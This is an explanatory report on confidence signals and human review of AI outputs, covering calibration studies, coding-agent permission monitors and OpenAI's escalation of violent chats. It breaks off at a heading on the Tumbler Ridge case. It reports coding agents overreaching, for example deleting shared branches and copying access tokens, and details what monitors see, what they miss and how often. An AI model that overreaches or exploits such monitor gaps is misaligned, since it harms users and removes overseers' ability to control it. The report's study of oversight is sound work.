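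A language model's confidence may not match its accuracy, or may not rank right answers above wrong ones. Expected calibration error measures the first problem by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured both for GPT-4-turbo when it predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The calibration error was about 0.22 for both output probabilities and stated confidence. AUROC was 0.64 for output probabilities but only 0.55 for stated confidence, so stated confidence was nearly useless for choosing which cases to review.

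Labelled examples can correct a model's stated confidence levels more easily than the way those levels rank its answers. Suppose a deployer finds that answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 70% of the time, and answers with a stated 90% are right 60% of the time. It can replace 95% with 70% and 90% with 60%, but reviewers will still see the answers in the same order. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a standard correction of this kind left the order unchanged in all 22 combinations of model and task.

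Output probabilities are not always better than stated confidence for judging when to trust an answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read its probability. The probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. A deployer that can get the probabilities should take them from the request that produced the answer.

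Which measure of a model's confidence is better calibrated can also depend on the language. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for output probabilities. In English the two errors were about equal, so a deployer that tested its monitor only in English would not notice this gap.

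### A second model that predicts errors

A deployer can also combine the signals, as Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) do for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their monitor answers each question about a text or video with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive because evidence is missing, and 3 for inconclusive because the definition does not settle the case. Since the whole decision is one token, the software can read the decision's probability directly.

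The software then turns each answer into features. Some describe the output probabilities, such as the highest one, the gap between the top two, and how evenly probability is spread across the top five. Others record the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from very low to very high. Two more record whether the monitor gave either kind of inconclusive answer.

A second model, a ridge regression, learns from past cases with known answers to predict whether the monitor is right. It takes a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights, which helps when several features carry nearly the same information. Its output is the estimated probability that the monitor is right. If this probability reaches a threshold, the software accepts the monitor's answer. Otherwise it sends the case to a reviewer.

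The monitor's two inconclusive answers, missing evidence and unclear policy, call for different responses. Evidence is missing if a customer asks a pharmacy about doubling a dose without naming the medicine. The policy is unclear if the draft reply recommends a herbal remedy and the pharmacy's rules do not cover those. Bachar and colleagues would send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use cases with unclear policy to improve the rules or retrain the model. One rule change can settle many later cases. A senior reviewer can help with missing evidence only if they can obtain it, so asking the customer may be better. The experiments tested whether these answers helped to predict errors, but not whether the monitor had chosen the right reason.

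The researchers tested nine models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. One dataset had 1,680 English texts that people had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. The table compares the second model's AUROC with the best AUROC among three simpler measures that use only output probabilities.

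| Monitor | Material | Best simpler measure | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 0.836 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Text | 0.822 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Video | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | Video | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Video | 0.752 | 0.683 |

The second model did better on text for all seven monitors with results, though the gain for GPT-4o was negligible. It did better on video for only three of nine monitors. One likely reason is that it had about 800 training examples for video, compared with about 3,500 for text. The video test also contained only 45 errors for each monitor, so small differences in the video results mean little.

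For most monitors on text, removing the output probabilities raised costs more than removing anything else, so a deployer whose provider withholds them loses the most useful part of the method. Stated confidence also helped, since removing it raised costs by roughly 5–15%.

Bachar and colleagues also had the monitors write three steps of reasoning before answering. This raised confidence without improving calibration, and they left this variant out of their reported results. Written reasoning may not always have this effect. When Jung and colleagues averaged the output probabilities from 20 written lines of reasoning, the calibration error of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 0.374 to 0.292. That method requires 20 answers per case, and the error was still large.

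### Testing the cost assumption

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, an estimate based on the business lost when customers leave. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile only when the monitor has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, which means a score below 0.36. If reviewers correct only 80% of the errors they see, that chance has to exceed 80%. Yet when the researchers tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70, the cheapest was consistently near 0.5. At a score of 0.5, a review costs 0.64 of an error but prevents an expected loss of only 0.5 of an error, even if reviewers are always right.

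Their cost formula explains much of the gap. It adds the full cost of an error for each one the system misses and subtracts that cost for each one a reviewer catches, so catching an error counts twice. Under this formula, trusting an answer with a chance e of being wrong costs e, while reviewing it costs 0.64 − e. The two are equal when e is 0.32, or a score of 0.68. The tuned threshold lies about halfway between 0.36 and 0.68.

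Rebalancing the training data widens the gap from 64% rather than helping to explain it. The monitors were right on 80–90% of the videos, so the researchers removed some of the correct cases to give the second model a larger share of errors to learn from. This makes the second model overestimate the chance of error in ordinary traffic. If a third of the correct cases were removed, a predicted 50% chance of error would really be about 40%.

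The double counting also exaggerates the savings. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the reported cost fell from $127 without review to $38 with it, a saving of 70%. But the published accuracy scores imply that the 148 reviewed cases included about 105 of the 150 errors, leaving 45. The reviews cost as much as 95 errors, so the total cost is equivalent to 140 errors, compared with 150 without review, a saving of about 7%. The second model still does much better than the best simpler measure, which sent 331 cases to reviewers and would cost as much as 245 errors in total.

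By Chow's rule, a review at this price is never worthwhile on a yes-or-no question where a wrong yes and a wrong no cost the same, because the software can switch a doubtful answer to its opposite at no cost. Inconclusive answers are an exception because they have no opposite. But many deployers face much more expensive errors. At the pharmacy, a harmful reply costs a hundred times as much as a review.

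### A guaranteed rate of agreement with people

Jung and colleagues choose the threshold without assuming that confidence is calibrated. Their monitor compares two summaries or two chatbot answers and predicts which one people would prefer. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method looks for a confidence threshold above which the monitor meets that target.

The first step is to estimate confidence with what the paper calls simulated annotators. The model receives five choices by one person and predicts how that person would judge a new pair. The software repeats this with examples from five people and averages the output probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers, the method cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

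Most of that improvement seems to come from asking the same question several times with varied prompts, rather than from imitating people. When the researchers put random choices in the examples, the calibration error was still only 0.113. On summaries, real choices helped more, with an error of 0.039 compared with 0.079 for random ones.

The software then uses about 500 cases that people have labelled to set the threshold. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it gradually. At each threshold, it counts how often the monitor disagrees with people and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, with 90% confidence. It stops before that limit exceeds the target.

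For example, suppose the user accepts up to 10% disagreement. At a strict threshold, the monitor decides 200 of the labelled cases and disagrees with people on 12. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so this threshold passes. At a looser threshold, it decides 300 and disagrees on 25. The observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the software keeps the stricter threshold.

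A raw confidence threshold of 0.90 for GPT-4-turbo reached 90% agreement in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the summary data. The full method reached it in 90.8%.

The full method also escalates cases from one model to another. Mistral-7B judges each case first. If its confidence is below a set threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. Each model has its own threshold, which the software sets using the labelled cases that the earlier models declined. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system gives no verdict, and a deployer could pass the case to a person.

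With a target of 85% agreement with people on real chatbot conversations, the three models decided 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions. When GPT-4 decided every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. Simulating five people instead of one raised the share of decided cases only from 60.9% to 63.2% and cost more than four times as much.

The remaining 37% of cases would go to people, who also find them harder. On average, 90% of human judges agreed with the majority on cases the models decided, compared with 82% on cases the models declined. A second reviewer may therefore be useful for the declined cases.

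The guarantee applies to the average over the cases that the models decide, not to any single case or group. It holds with 90% probability, so about one in ten sets of labelled cases may produce a threshold that does not meet the guarantee. It also covers agreement with people, which is not the same as accuracy. *CS-WCP* (2026), which studies related guarantees, warns that such guarantees do not show that a model is unbiased, accurate or fit to decide alone.

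A monitor for rare harms needs a target other than agreement with human reviewers. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, a monitor that classified every case as harmless would agree with perfect reviewers 99.9% of the time and catch nothing. A random set of 500 labelled cases would more likely than not contain no harmful ones, so the pharmacy would need to test the catch rate separately, on cases that people had already labelled harmful.

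### How changed data breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose the pharmacy sets its threshold on English replies, and the monitor agrees with people on 90% of the cases it decides. Later, 40% of the cases it decides are in Portuguese, and it agrees with people on only 70% of those. Overall agreement falls to 82% with the threshold unchanged, and the pharmacy would not know without new labels.

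Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by taking the labelled cases from conversations with some chatbots and the test cases from conversations with others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs, but with a target of 85%, the share of cases the models decided fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. The test kept the same kinds of questions and human judges, so it provides little evidence about how well the guarantee would hold for a new language or a deliberate attack.

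A language model's stated confidence can be much less accurate on data unlike the data used to tune it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models using the average confidence they stated for their most common answer. The calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar data and 30.5 on unfamiliar data. Additional training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but the error remained higher on unfamiliar data.

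The method also needs disagreement to fall as confidence rises, and this pattern can weaken as the number of possible answers grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often the pattern fails in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, using a scale where 0 is a perfect order and about 0.5 is random. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among summaries, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20.

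One method is to make a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, and then choose from it only if confidence is high enough. If each stage succeeds at least 95% of the time, overall agreement with people's preferences is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

### How much review a reliability target requires

A deployer can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how many cases people must review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, answered the question and stated its confidence. That stated confidence was the only signal used to choose cases for review.

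The researchers used half the cases to set a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time. A system passed if the lower limit of its estimated reliability, including the reviewers' decisions, was at least 76%. The table shows six of the systems that passed.

| System | Correct without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Share sent to reviewers |
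|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review, which would be 960 more reviews for 10,000 audits. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, so about 84% of its answers that were kept were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

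Because Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five confidence levels, no threshold short of full review met the reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best ordering of outputs by confidence among the 16 systems, but its threshold could also move only in large steps. The threshold it used gave an estimated reliability of 87%, so some of its reviews were not needed to meet the target.

A target of 76% accuracy is modest for medical work, but the study could not set it much higher. To allow for chance, the researchers chose thresholds that reached five percentage points above the target on the first half of the cases. An 85% target therefore required 90% accuracy on those cases. The reviewers themselves were assumed to be 90% accurate, so every system had to send more than 90% of cases to them. More accurate reviewers would help more with this problem than a better threshold would.

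The study also assumed the reviewers' accuracy without testing it. Escalated cases may be harder than average, and people may be right less often on them. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time. Across all targets, lowering the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases under review from 53% to 76%.

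### "Indeterminate" answers and low confidence

The systems could also answer "indeterminate", either because the record lacked data or because the case was medically ambiguous. This was the correct answer for 150 of the 750 cases. If a blood test is missing from the record, a system that answers "lack of data" with 95% confidence may be right, and a reviewer would often only confirm it. Low confidence, however, indicates that the answer may be wrong, whether it is yes, no or indeterminate.

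Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent every indeterminate answer to a person and applied a confidence threshold to the other answers. On average, it sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold alone, although they had expected sending every indeterminate answer to waste reviews. Indeterminate answers were right 49% of the time, while yes and no answers were right 76% of the time, so the type of answer helped to predict errors.

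The rule's weakness is that it sends every indeterminate answer to people, however confident the model is. When confidence alone decided which cases were reviewed, Opus 5 could reach an estimated reliability of 80% with 10.4% of cases under review. Under the rule, it required 19.2%. Even if a later version became much better at recognising missing data, the rule would still send all those answers to people. A deployer can instead use the type of answer as one signal among several, as Bachar and colleagues do, and set its weight using labelled cases.

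## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot's reply or a hospital audit is text that somebody can check before relying on it. The user describes a task, such as repairing a failing test, and the language model inside the agent proposes a step, which may be to read or edit a file, run a command or contact a website. A program on the user's computer carries out the step and returns the output, and the model then chooses the next one. A long task can take hundreds of steps, some of them irreversible. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent errors, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project, from a shared server. Other logged cases include copying an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and trying to alter a live database. Each time, the model was pursuing the user's goal but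 went further than the user had intended.

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before every risky step. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026, and its Manual mode still does. The agent can read files freely but needs permission for most edits, commands and network requests. The user reviews every request, with no automated monitor screening them first.

### Why approving every command fails

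Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of reviewing prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python".

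*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects these habits to incidents. Weak user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt shows a command but not its effect on the user's files, so "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. Reducing the number of prompts would help users who are tired, but not users who can't tell what a command does.

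*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, software that learned a user's preferences from past approvals would partly learn when the user had stopped reading. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, instead of simply becoming careless.

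### How auto mode decides

Auto mode hands the approvals to a monitor. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a preview for Team customers in March 2026, and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. An action goes through these steps:

1. The program applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the monitor.
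2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. The exceptions include edits to the agent's own settings.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, a language model that runs separately from the agent. It first acts as a fast filter and answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the same model considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Auto mode blocks the action only if this slower check also goes against it.
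5. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total count persists throughout the session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a prompted action.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two changes since March. The agent used to receive a written reason with each refusal, but in most sessions it now gets only the words "Blocked by classifier", which give it less guidance towards a safer route. A run with no user present also no longer shuts down at the limit. The program refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so an overnight run has neither a person nor a shutdown to back up the monitor.

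Auto mode therefore has no review band. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built something closer to one. Vorwerck describes how a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode came out.

Users can still require human approval for particular actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a rule for pushes, which upload changes to a shared copy of the code. The rule requires the user's approval for each push, whatever the monitor would have decided. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

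### What the monitor receives

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent trying to finish a task can write a plausible justification for its next step, such as a claim that the user implicitly agreed to it earlier, and the monitor might accept this as evidence. Without the explanation, the monitor has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

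Auto mode also withholds the outputs of commands and the contents of files and web pages, because a stranger may have written them and included instructions. Anthropic tested a version that passed on both explanations and outputs, and it did worse on overreaching actions. A version that also withheld the user's messages had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

Withholding command outputs from a monitor can cause it to miss wrong actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the monitor receives the number but not the list that shows whose job it is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as monitors, with and without command outputs. Even when the user's request stated exactly which jobs the agent could cancel, the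 monitors missed 60% of wrong cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them.

Anthropic has since made part of this change. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the program itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor, so the monitor gets this fact without the agent's account of it.

### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the monitor for false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and for misses on 52 real actions that overreached.

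| Stage | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning check can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it removes false alarms and adds misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the base rate of overreach. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 overreaches. In 10,000 actions, the reasoning check then lets about one more harmful action through and prevents about 810 false alarms. If each false alarm delays the agent by ten seconds, the check saves two and a quarter hours. That saving would justify losing a scratch file but not a customer database.

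The second stage also keeps false alarms from quickly using up the limit of 20 blocks. With the filter alone, they would reach the limit after about 235 actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With the second stage, the false alarm rate is 0.4%, so reaching the limit takes about 5,000 actions.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, nine of which were missed. The true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

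Blocks in live use don't show that a monitor is stopping harmful actions unless someone checks what was blocked. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Danger and consent

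In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a forced push (which overwrites the history of a shared project), but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it took one user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission for a forced push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later.

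The command itself usually shows whether an action is dangerous, but whether the user consented to it depends on how broadly to interpret what they said in the conversation. The same force push is overreach after "clean up the repo" and legitimate after "force-push this branch", and Anthropic instructs the monitor to distinguish the two cases. The company tried rewording the monitor's instructions to reduce errors in judging consent, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

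One way round the problem is to block some actions even if the user consents to them. Auto mode has soft blocks, which an explicit request can lift, and hard blocks, which no request can lift. Sending data to an outside destination is hard-blocked, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can also set limits in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and the monitor enforces them. However, the program may drop that message when it condenses a long conversation, so a rule written outside the conversation is safer.

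Anthropic described the 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approved every action. This comparison did not establish how carefully people approve actions in practice.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment tested whether people would approve a dangerous command from a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

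The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate stayed flat.

The monitor let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, about 5%. Having these testers review every command the monitor let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The cost calculation for the pharmacy left no review band when reviewers were this weak.

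Several things limit the result. Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so a wrong approval could not damage anything they cared about. People guarding their own database might read more closely, so the test probably made human review look worse than it is. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test left out the questions of consent that the monitor handles worst.

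The published results also leave out false alarms in this experiment. The catch rate is hard to judge without them, because a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall from 17% to 5% is due to which testers got that far rather than to fatigue.

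None of this makes ordinary prompt-by-prompt review likely to be good. The gap is 75 percentage points, and it fits what users' settings already suggested. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which makes sense only if they review more attentively than the testers did.

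People can do better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. They approved or refused 18 actions described in plain language, and stopped about 60% of the seven that went beyond the task. While 21% approved a public post about their trip, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

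The prompts in that study were few, readable and often worth refusing, whereas a coding session has many prompts, mostly harmless and in technical language. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for them to decide, including all seven overreaching ones. They stopped 54% of the overreaching actions, so a shorter queue alone did not improve the result, at least in a session this brief.

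Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

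### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that prevents it from changing files outside permitted folders or using the network. It needs approval only for actions outside these limits. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the approval requests to a monitor instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division of work with figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode the user would have received 720 approval requests.

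On requests that users had approved, the monitor agreed 99.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% is not quite a false-alarm rate, because users approve some dangerous commands and the monitor is right to refuse those. OpenAI measured catch rates on artificial cases, since its own traffic contains few dangerous ones:

- The monitor stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.
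- It stopped 99.3% of actions that resulted from instructions planted in material the agent had read.
- On a hard benchmark of longer sequences it scored 96.1%. A sequence counted as caught if the monitor rejected any action in it, which is easier than stopping the harmful action itself.

The 90.3% is higher than auto mode's 83% on real overreaching actions, but each company chose its own cases, so the figures don't show which product is better.

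According to OpenAI's Auto-review documentation, the Codex monitor receives command outputs and the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything. It interrupts the agent after denying three actions in a row or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the monitor reviews the retry and may refuse it again.

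Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. The monitor can be wrong or misled, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. They do not expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or cause harm without crossing the sandbox boundary.

### 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable figure for auto mode, a miss rate of 81%. The team wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing stored files. The goal was always clear, but the requests could leave open which objects the agent might touch or how much damage a mistake would do.

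Claude Code made 253 changes in response. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the paper, reports that 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised and that auto mode let 115 of those through.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the monitor. The monitor examined the other 91 overreaching changes and missed 64, or 70%. Agents often edited files because the command-line tool they expected was missing, so the overall miss rate of 81% depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. Letting project edits skip the monitor is still a weakness, because some of them had the same effect as a command that the monitor would have examined.

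The cases also differ from Anthropic's 52, each of which a person had already recognised as overreach. Ji and colleagues deliberately made it hard to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones. They attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a different workload "rather than a contradiction". Neither figure is the miss rate for everyday use, because measuring that would require a random sample of sessions.

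Yang and colleagues later gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to a third agent, Qwen Code. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Test | Product | Overreaching actions | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | Claude Code | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | Claude Code | 142 | 81% | 20% |
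| Ji and colleagues, changes the monitor examined | Claude Code | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 84 | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 31% |

The drop from 70% to 54% for Claude Code may be due to chance. The monitor originally missed 13 of the 24 actions. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions in two further runs, it missed 10 in one and 16 in the other. A more worrying result is that none of the three monitors blocked overreaching actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

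The miss rate also doesn't measure how often an agent overreaches. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 overreaching actions and Codex's proposed 84. Of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 13 finished with unauthorised changes, as did 54 of Codex's.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each action had broken. For 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A monitor could only guess at such a rule. If it had instead refused whenever the request was vague, as Anthropic's instructions suggest, it would also have stopped many authorised actions.

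When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False alarms fell to 2–3%. Using a more capable model as the monitor did not bring a comparable improvement. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code, and fell from ten to one for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and the program blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

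In some of Codex's remaining misses, the monitor detected the lack of consent but approved the action anyway, which reverses the pattern that Anthropic found. In one run with the rules stated, the Codex monitor rated 76 of the 84 overreaching actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A deployer that wants to require consent regardless of the risk rating has to write that requirement into the monitor's rules.

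### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't compare how often users catch dangerous actions. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, dangerous text appeared only in prompts for single commands, so the results don't show how many people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

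There are still good reasons to prefer plans. A plan arrives once, before any damage, and describes the work in ordinary language. It also lets the user supply the rules that were missing from the 128 requests, such as whose files the agent may delete and in which environment. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with those rules included, the three agents proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But these rules came from the answer key and were complete, while a user's own rules would have gaps.

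Asking people for general rules in advance works less well. Yan had another 35 participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw in those prompts. Overall, the share of overreach they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who had no rules and decided every action. With a plan, the user only has to decide what the agent may do in the task at hand.

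## ChatGPT conversations about violence and the decision to call the police

When a ChatGPT conversation turns to violence, OpenAI's reviewers have to judge whether the user will hurt anyone, but the conversation may not contain enough evidence to tell. A developer reviewing a coding agent, by contrast, can read the command it proposes. OpenAI may report the user to the police, which is its most serious response. It can raise a false alarm by reporting someone who would never have attacked anyone, or miss an attacker by not reporting them.

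### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that amounts to three stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Question | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Does this look like a violation or a threat? | A flag or no action |
| First review | Trained staff | Did the user break the rules, and might they act? | Dismissal, a ban or escalation |
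| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases | Is there an imminent and credible risk to others? | A police report or no report |

Reviewers also consider the user's behaviour over time. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user and may close their other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. Only a small share of cases involving violence go beyond a ban to the investigation stage.

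A reviewer can be confident about banning a user but very unsure about calling the police. Reviewers can usually tell from the text whether the user broke the rules, but whether the user will attack someone depends on facts that may never come up in the chat, such as access to weapons.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced some responses milder than calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Software can take these steps at little risk because a novelist flagged by mistake loses only a conversation or some access, while a wrongful police visit is much harder to undo.

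### The Tumbler Ridge case

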